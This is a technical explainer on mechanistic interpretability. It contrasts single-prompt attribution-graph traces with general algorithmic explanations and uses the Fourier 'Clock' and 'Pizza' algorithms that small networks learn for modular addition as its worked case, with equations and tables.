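# From single-input mechanistic traces to general algorithmic explanations of neural networks

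## What a single-input trace shows and what a general explanation must add

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are good, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it runs.

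A *single-input trace* describes the internal steps a network took to produce one output from one input. A *general algorithmic explanation* claims that one stated procedure describes the network's computation on every input in a stated domain, such as all pairs of two-digit numbers. Traces have become easy to produce. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in a 2025 review of circuit research that users of the public website Neuronpedia had already generated more than 7,000 of them. It is much less clear when a set of traces supports a general explanation.

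### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position, the *residual stream*, as a running sum. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any point is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

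Two kinds of layer take turns. If $x$ is the stream at one position, then one round of both is

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The sum runs over *attention heads*, which move information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, the weights $A_{ij}$ that set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and separately multiplies what it takes by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$. Its contribution at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. The pattern depends on the text in a nonlinear way, but once the pattern is known, the rest is multiplication and addition, which the tracing method below relies on. The *MLP block* (for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, through a large set of neurons that each apply a nonlinear function. Before each layer, the model normalises the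 stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable it is as the next token.

A *circuit* is a subset of these parts and connections that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the word first meant a graph whose edges were the network's own weights, but many papers now use it more loosely for any subgraph whose edges carry a score from some attribution or intervention. In the coarsest circuits, the *components* are whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

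### Ablation and patching

The direct way to find out whether a part of a network matters is to interfere with it. *Ablation* removes the part's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

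*Activation patching* is more targeted because the replacement comes from a second input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a standard example with three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the landmarks. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

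The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find parts that respond to which leader it is. It will miss any part that marks the answer as a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs. The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose a part C gives the right answer only when A and B both work correctly. Copying A's activation from a good run into a corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, since B is still corrupted, and a researcher who stopped there would leave A out of the circuit. Copying A's corrupted activation into a good run does break the answer. If C needs only one of the two, copying A's good activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, and copying its corrupted activation into the good run doesn't break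 it.

They argue that a patching result holds for the distribution of prompts behind it and implies nothing about other prompts. They recommend narrow variations for exploration. To confirm a circuit, they recommend varying every variable in the hypothesis across a wide distribution of prompts, replacing all activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones, and checking that the behaviour survives. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour under this kind of test.

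### Features and transcoders

Attention heads and MLP blocks are large units, and each has many unrelated functions. Single neurons are smaller, but a typical neuron also responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks to find *features*, which are learned units that are each active on few inputs and usually meant to represent one concept.

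A *transcoder* is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP block using such features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP block, $z$ lists the feature activations, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion. Training minimises the squared gap between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the real block's output, plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most features at zero. The older *sparse autoencoder* has the same form but reconstructs its own input, so it breaks up what the model represents and leaves the MLP's computation unopened. In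 a blind comparison on the model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse-autoencoder features. Neither is strictly necessary for tracing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features, and traced circuits on the neurons directly.

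One reason Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders was that patching on one input doesn't show how features interact on other inputs. Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to activate on one input. This doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether it stays inactive in some texts where the Polish feature is active. With transcoders, a feature's direct contribution to a later feature at the same position is its activation on the given input times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product, often called a virtual weight, is the same for every input.

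### Building an attribution graph for one prompt

An *attribution graph* combines these pieces into a trace. Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its edges represent the direct effects of those features on one another. Ameisen and colleagues built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG".

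The method starts by running the model on the prompt and replacing the neurons of every MLP block with transcoder features. These features come from a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for the research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active at each token.

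Without correction, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. Each layer and position therefore gets an *error term*, a fixed vector equal to the gap between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. With these terms added, the activations and logits match the original's exactly on this prompt. An error term represents what the features failed to capture, and it has no incoming edges and no interpretation.

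Next they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values from this run. What remains between one feature's output and another feature's input is a chain of additions and multiplications by constants, so the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the total strength of all the direct paths between the two. A source with activation 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1.5. Adding up all the edges that enter a feature gives its input before its activation threshold applies. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind an open-source version of the method, one backward pass through the frozen model yields the effects of all earlier nodes on a given target, with no approximation. Their software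 starts from the ten likeliest next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is to prune it. Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the logits, summed over every path through the graph, and keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the total. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about five-hundredfold. A person then groups similar nodes into "supernodes" and uses them to describe how the model produced its output. In the acronym example, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the right initial in the right place, and those feed features that promote "DAG".

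The explanation drawn from a graph is a hypothesis even for its own prompt, because the graph describes the substitute model and the original may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested graphs by ablating features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same perturbations in both models. One layer downstream, the responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

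Freezing makes the edges exact but also ties the graph to its prompt. The attention patterns, normalisation denominators and error terms are copied from a single run. Changing a word in the prompt changes these values, the list of active features, and the strength of every connection that passes through an attention head. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, describes the frozen model as locally linear around the given input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but drifts away from it elsewhere.

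Freezing attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't explain why a head took information from one position rather than others. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show why the earlier "Sally" was selected. In the simpler models where researchers understand this behaviour, a head picks out "Sally" because the token before it matches the current token, "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* offers graphs with dedicated attention nodes. Both make the trace more complete, but it still covers only one prompt.

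### Execution traces and algorithms

In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A program's execution trace records the instructions it carried out on one input, so it omits any branch the program did not take. Similarly, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without directly showing how it computes x + y for any x and y.

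A toy example shows the gap between a single-input trace and a general explanation. Two small networks each receive two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and output the sum of the values held by their two internal units. In the formula network, the units hold $a$ and $b$ themselves. In the table network, each unit looks up its value in a stored table. The first unit's table maps $a$ from 1 to 1 and from 2 to 7, and the second unit's table maps $b$ from 0 to 4 and from 2 to 2.

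| Input $(a, b)$ | Formula network | Table network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| (2, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| (1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

On the input (1, 2), the two networks match in both their outputs and their internals: each has two units with the values 1 and 2, two edges of strength 1, and a total of 3. A perfect trace of that run, with no error terms and nothing pruned, fits both networks equally well, so distinguishing them requires another input. Real graphs are slightly less limited because researchers label features by looking at many other texts that activate them, but the edges still come from a single input.

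The review describes work at Goodfire on how the small model GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature in the graph for this prompt activates only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers. Another promotes large numbers whatever the year, and a third promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no evident use here. We can't infer from this graph how the model would complete the sentence if the war started in 1768. The Goodfire researchers suggested that a family of graphs over many inputs might give a more global view.

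A single-input trace can still support a narrower claim. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, with no guarantee that it operates in others. They also say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are a selected sample.

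To generalize from a single trace, a researcher first has to state an input domain. The claim "the model adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by this procedure" covers 10,000 inputs, and a single counterexample among them would refute it. Without a stated domain, "the model adds" is too vague to refute.

The claim also needs a way to match parts across inputs, which the tools make difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve; each feature covered only some of the prompts. Two graphs can therefore share a mechanism but have few nodes in common, which is why Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues regard the generality they find by looking for shared features as a lower bound. The same difficulty affects the main remedy proposed in the 2025 review, which is to develop automatic methods for merging graphs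 from several prompts. According to the review, researchers have often found known algorithms by studying many related prompts together and distilling what they share. The review lists merging as an open question, alongside training new substitute models that preserve the relationships between inputs. Averaging scores over prompts is easier, but as Dunefsky and colleagues note, an average no longer shows how much a connection mattered on any single input.

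A merged graph also describes only the inputs already traced. An algorithm must include a rule that predicts what the network does on other inputs. For the formula network, the rule is that the units hold $a$ and $b$, which gives the internal values and the output for (2, 2) before anyone runs the network on that input.

The rule then needs a test that it could fail, and checking outputs alone may be too weak. Suppose the table network had the right entry for every digit from 0 to 9. It would match the formula network on all 100 pairs of digits, so comparing their outputs on those pairs could not tell them apart. An ablation could, because deleting the first unit's entry for 7 spoils only the sums in which $a$ is 7, whereas the formula network has no part used only for 7.

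## Modular addition: an algorithm visible only across many inputs

In modular addition, counting restarts from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The task suits interpretability research because a small network can learn it and researchers can run that network on every possible input. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds modulo 113.

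Nanda and colleagues' transformer has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and no normalisation. It reads three tokens, $a$, $b$ and "=", and gives a logit to each possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes over the training data, a late jump that researchers call *grokking*. Because the finished network also gets the other 70% of pairs right, it can't just be storing the training answers and must use some regularity of modular addition.

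### Finding waves in a list of inputs

Pick any single number inside the network that depends on $a$, such as one entry of the embedding vector, and write down its value for every $a$ from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is the modulus. The *discrete Fourier transform* rewrites this list as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency $k$ goes through $k$ full cycles as $a$ runs through the list. For an odd $p$, any list $f$ has the form

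$$f(a) = m + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\left[A_k\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p} + B_k\sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right], \qquad A_k = \frac{2}{p}\sum_{a=0}^{p-1} f(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p}$$

where $m$ is the average of the list and $B_k$ has the same formula as $A_k$ with a sine. To get a coefficient, we multiply the list by the wave, entry by entry, and add up the results. The total is large if the list rises and falls with the wave and close to zero if the two are out of step. For $p = 113$ there are 56 frequencies, since higher ones only repeat the lower ones at whole numbers.

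For $p = 7$, the transform of the list 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22 has $A_2 = 1$ and zeros everywhere else, so the list is the cosine wave of frequency 2, even though it looks irregular.

A trace of the network on $a = 3$ contains one entry of this list, 0.62. The wave of frequency 2 fits that entry, but so does a wave of frequency 1 with a suitable shift, a constant, or an arbitrary stored table. Tracing more of the network on that input doesn't help, because even a complete trace of one input to Nanda and colleagues' transformer has only one entry from each of several hundred such lists. One run isn't enough to compute $A_k$, because its formula sums over every $a$.

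A quantity that depends on both inputs, such as a neuron's activation, has a 113 × 113 table of values instead of a list. The two-dimensional version of the transform rewrites this table as a sum of products, each a wave in $a$ times a wave in $b$.

### The algorithm

The network represents the number $a$ as a rotation by the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, using the pair $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. The embedding matrix has a separate entry for each number, so, as Nanda explained on the podcast AXRP (2023), the network only has to memorise 113 values of each wave and never learns the sine function in general.

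The next step combines the two rotations into one. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, the angle for the sum is $\alpha + \beta$, and the angle-addition identities give its cosine and sine:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Each product has one factor that depends on $a$ and one that depends on $b$. Multiplying two inputs is the hard part for a network, and the attention heads and the MLP block each do some of it. Reducing the sum modulo 113 needs no separate step, because 113 steps make a whole number of full turns. A sum of 120 therefore lands on the same point as 7.

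Finally the network scores each candidate answer $c$ by rotating backwards by $w_k c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given $c$, the values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so the output weights can store them. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over a few frequencies $w_k$. When $c$ is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. For other values of $c$, the cosines differ and partly cancel. Later work named this algorithm the Clock and found a different one, the Pizza, in other networks trained on the same task.

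The whole computation fits on a page for modulus 7. Let $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, so the correct answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4°. The number 3 becomes 154.3° (cosine −0.90, sine 0.43) and 5 becomes 257.1° (cosine −0.22, sine −0.97). The first identity gives $(-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62$, and the second gives about 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle for 1. Scoring all seven answers at each frequency gives:

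| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone ranks the right answer first, but its neighbours 0 and 2 are close behind at 0.62. Each frequency has different near misses, so adding the scores widens the gap. The effect is much stronger modulo 113, where frequency 14 gives an answer that is off by 8 a score of 0.998, almost tying it with the right answer, while frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990. Using all 56 frequencies would give every wrong answer a total of exactly −0.5, as in the table, but the transformer uses only five.

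### Four lines of evidence

Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that working out the algorithm took a week and a half of staring at the weights, plus another week or two of refinement. The published evidence for the algorithm has four parts.

Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the embedding matrix across the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 wave frequencies had appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Later in the network, one head's attention pattern repeated with frequency 35, and one neuron's activation with frequency 42. In the logits, 20 of the 12,769 possible products of waves stood out, four for each of the five key frequencies.

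This evidence could be a side effect of some other computation, so they also examined the mechanism. A single 113 × 512 matrix describes how the neurons affect the logits (ignoring a direct path around the MLP block, which did not matter for accuracy). If the network uses this algorithm, the matrix should depend on only ten directions in neuron activation space, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency. A matrix of that form matched the real one with a residual under 0.55% of the real matrix's size. The activations along the ten directions should then follow $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Over all input pairs, these formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The cosine identity also requires the product of cosines and the product of sines to have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. For frequency 14, the measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6.

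They also fitted the logits with a weighted sum of the five scores $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. With only five adjustable coefficients, the fit explained 95% of the variance across all 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula that uses waves of one frequency and their products explains over 85% of the neuron's variance. These neurons therefore fall into groups by frequency, and each group's output weights contain only waves of that frequency. The formula fits the remaining 79 neurons less well, and the published account doesn't describe them individually.

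The ablations tested whether any of this matters to the output. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss, an error score that is about 4.7 for uniform guessing and was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for the intact network:

| Intervention | Resulting loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
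| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the proposed algorithm slightly improved the network's performance. This is strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to produce the right answers, but it also means the algorithm doesn't completely describe the network, since the original contained something else that made it slightly worse.

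Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss during training with only the key frequencies kept, and separately with only those frequencies removed. In the first 1,400 passes the network memorised its training pairs, and removing the key frequencies made little difference. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its performance on those pairs depended increasingly on the key frequencies, although its accuracy on them stayed perfect and the test loss stayed high. Weight decay, a pressure during training towards smaller weights, then removed most of what the network had memorised, and test performance jumped. This suggests that the same network answered its training pairs correctly by a kind of lookup early on and by the Fourier algorithm later. The measure assumes that memorised answers are spread evenly over all frequencies, which Nanda described on AXRP as probably fine in practice but not entirely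 obvious.

Nanda also said there that more lines of evidence help less when they share assumptions. The methods used on modular addition range from reading weights to intervening on activations, but they all assume the Fourier transform is the right way to look at the network.

The results held up fairly well in other training runs. Networks trained from four more random seeds had three or four key frequencies each, with a different set each time. Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised had learned some variation of the algorithm. The fit was looser in some networks. In one trained on 80% of the pairs, the key frequencies explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had embeddings that were not concentrated on a few frequencies. *Grokking Can Be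 Steered* (2026) repeated the frequency ablations modulo 31, adding a control that keeps or removes frequencies at random, and found that those networks also relied on a small set of input frequencies.

### What came from the weights and what needed every input

Some of this evidence required no runs of the network at all:

| Step of the algorithm | Read from the weights | Measured by running all pairs |
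|---|---|---|
| Turn numbers into waves | Frequencies in the embedding matrix | Not needed |
| Multiply waves | The wave that sets each head's attention scores | Neuron activations, and the one-frequency formulas that fit them |
| Score the answers | The ten output directions | Activations along those directions, and the 95% fit to the logits |

The "=" token is the same in every input, so the attention score that a head gives to a number depends only on that number. Each head therefore has a lookup table with 113 entries, which Nanda and colleagues computed from the weights alone by multiplying matrices. In each table, a single wave explained between 92% and 99% of the variance. They also found from the weights that two heads multiply waves together, while the other two mostly make the embedded waves larger.

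This approach didn't work for the MLP block, because with a ReLU a neuron's response to pairs $(a, b)$ isn't a simple function of its weights. Nanda and colleagues instead ran the model on every pair and took the Fourier transform of the resulting table of each neuron's responses.

Even the evidence from weights covers many inputs at once. The embedding matrix shows a periodic pattern because it has a row for each of the 113 numbers. Every input is a pair of these numbers, whereas a language model has no weight matrix with a row for every prompt.

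The ablations also differ in how much they depend on the full table. To remove a frequency from the logits, Nanda and colleagues ran all the pairs first, then subtracted a pattern from the finished table. On AXRP, Nanda called this a weird thing to do and "reasonable to take issue with". The amount to subtract for one pair depends on the values for all the others, so the operation couldn't happen inside the network during a single run. The test with the ten output directions avoids this problem because those directions come from the weights, and a researcher can remove them from one pair's activations without knowing about any other pair. That test gave the loss of 5.27, so the case for the algorithm doesn't depend on the ablation that uses the full table.

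### How single-frequency neurons combine

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how hundreds of neurons, each handling one frequency, together produce a correct answer. The paper studies a simpler network with one layer of 512 neurons and no attention, trained on all 529 pairs modulo 23.

In their network, the input weights of each neuron form a cosine wave over the 23 numbers, and its output weights form a cosine wave of the same frequency over the 23 answers. The shifts of the two waves match as well. If the input wave has phase $\phi$ (its starting angle), the output wave has phase $2\phi$. To keep the algebra manageable, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring. A neuron of frequency $k$ then contributes to the logit for answer $j$ an amount proportional to

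$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w_k(x-y)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w_k(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(w_k j + 2\phi) + \cos(w_k(x+y+j) + 4\phi)\Big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the inputs and now $w_k = 2\pi k/23$. The term $\cos(w_k(x+y-j))$ is the score from the Fourier algorithm, and it is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The other two terms are noise, and they depend on $\phi$. In the trained network, the neurons of each frequency have phases spread almost evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when their contributions add up. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among biased voters.

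One flaw survives the vote. The factor in front of the brackets doesn't depend on $\phi$, so averaging over neurons can't remove it. Multiplying it out leaves, for each frequency,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w_k(x+y-j)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos(w_k(2x-j)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos(w_k(2y-j))$$

The last two terms peak at the wrong answers $2x$ and $2y$. He et al. give the example 3 + 7. Summed over all 11 frequencies, and ignoring the overall scale of the weights, the logit for the correct answer 10 is 10.5. The answers 6 and 14 get 4.75 each, and all the others get −1. The gap between 10.5 and 4.75 grows as the weights grow, so the network still ends up assigning nearly all the probability to the right answer. A trace of 3 + 7 would show the raised logits at 6 and 14, but we need the formula to see that these answers are twice 3 and twice 7 and to predict the false peaks for another pair.

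The account also explains a surprising result. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, the accuracy of random guessing, with $x$ or $x^3$. The ReLU equals half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$. When the phases are evenly spread, the $x$ half cancels across neurons, so only the symmetric $|x|$ half contributes to the output.

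The proof assumes squaring, evenly balanced phases and equal use of every frequency. Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five frequencies and does some of its multiplication in the attention heads, so the formula above doesn't apply to it unchanged. Matched phases do seem to be common. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks with separate weights for the two inputs, where the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Among neurons with a clear wave pattern, the correlation between the output phase and that sum was 0.9986. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons and aligned phases for a generalised form of modular addition.

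Finding these parts does not show that a network uses them to compute the right answer. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, the experimenters corrupted some training labels. At a noise level of 0.30, accuracy on held-out pairs fell below 1%, yet the neurons that still had a clear wave pattern fit the phase rule almost perfectly.

### Multiplication and the choice of basis

Ordinary Fourier waves suit addition because adding 1 to an input shifts the answer by one place, and a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to explain why training produces Fourier structure. In this explanation, each frequency develops almost independently of the others.

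Multiplication doesn't shift numbers by a constant amount, and for a while it seemed to need a much messier algorithm than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, but it did not try to explain the algorithm fully.

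Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the apparent density came from putting the inputs in the wrong order. The argument relies on the *discrete logarithm*. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 appears exactly once. The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent in this sequence. To multiply two numbers modulo 7, we add their exponents modulo 6 and raise 3 to the result. For 3 × 5, the exponents 1 and 5 add up to 6, which is 0 modulo 6, so the product is $3^0 = 1$. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

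A network can therefore multiply with the same rotations it would use to add, provided it assigns angles by exponent. Suppose it represents each number by the frequency-1 cosine of its exponent. In order of exponent, the values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, which is one smooth cycle. In numerical order, they are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, and the cycle is no longer visible.

Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero because it has no discrete logarithm. The analysis then applied the Fourier transform to the same trained network twice, with the inputs first in numerical order and then in order of exponent:

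| Measure | Numerical order | Order of exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding (0 = spread evenly, near 1 = concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Both columns use the full table of 12,544 pairs, so the number of inputs doesn't explain the difference. With the data in numerical order, a careful researcher could have examined every input and still concluded that the network had no simple algorithm. Besides many inputs, the researcher needs a suitable *basis*, meaning the set of patterns into which they break up the data.

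The order of the inputs comes from the arithmetic of the task, not from the network. The researcher can choose only which number's powers to use, and a different choice just relabels the frequencies. Reordering therefore isn't a serious problem here, though a researcher who could choose any order might make almost any network look simple. Finding the right order still required knowing what the network was computing, and nobody has an equivalent theory for most behaviours of language models.

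Reordering was in use before 2026. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), Doshi, He and colleagues used the discrete logarithm to construct weights that multiply, and showed that the weights of trained two-layer networks become periodic after the same reordering. Nguyen says, not quite accurately, that they analysed the network in the ordinary Fourier basis. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes a similar hidden regularity in a learning method that isn't a neural network. Nguyen's contribution is to show the periodicity in a transformer and to compare the two orders directly.

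The evidence for multiplication is also weaker than the evidence for addition. Nguyen found sparse frequencies in the embedding and periodic patterns in the neurons, but did not publish ablations to test whether the network depends on them. The pattern appeared for ten prime moduli between 59 and 113. When the random seed varied at modulus 113, it appeared in only about 80% of the networks, and Nguyen does not say what the rest had learned.

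## Modular addition across many trained networks: one algorithm or several

The Fourier algorithm describes how one network handles every input. A more general explanation would cover every network that learns the task, so we could study one and learn how the others work. The *universality hypothesis* is the broad version of this idea, that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. Modular addition became a test case when *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported two different algorithms in networks that got every answer right and differed mainly in their attention.

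### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/n$ and $n$ is the modulus. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues found, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The Pizza only averages the points. If $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$, then

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

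The average lies inside the circle, and the averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The angle of that line is half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double that angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily.

For example, 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. With $k = 1$, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The Clock adds these angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza averages the points (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) to get (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210° and half a radius from the centre. Doubling 210° also gives 420°. With absolute values in place of exact doubling, the result is about 63°, which is still closest to 2.

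The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ a different logit:

$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza depends on the distance between the inputs. Four sums that all equal 2 on the 12-hour clock show its effect:

| Sum | Clock score for the answer 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 |
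|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

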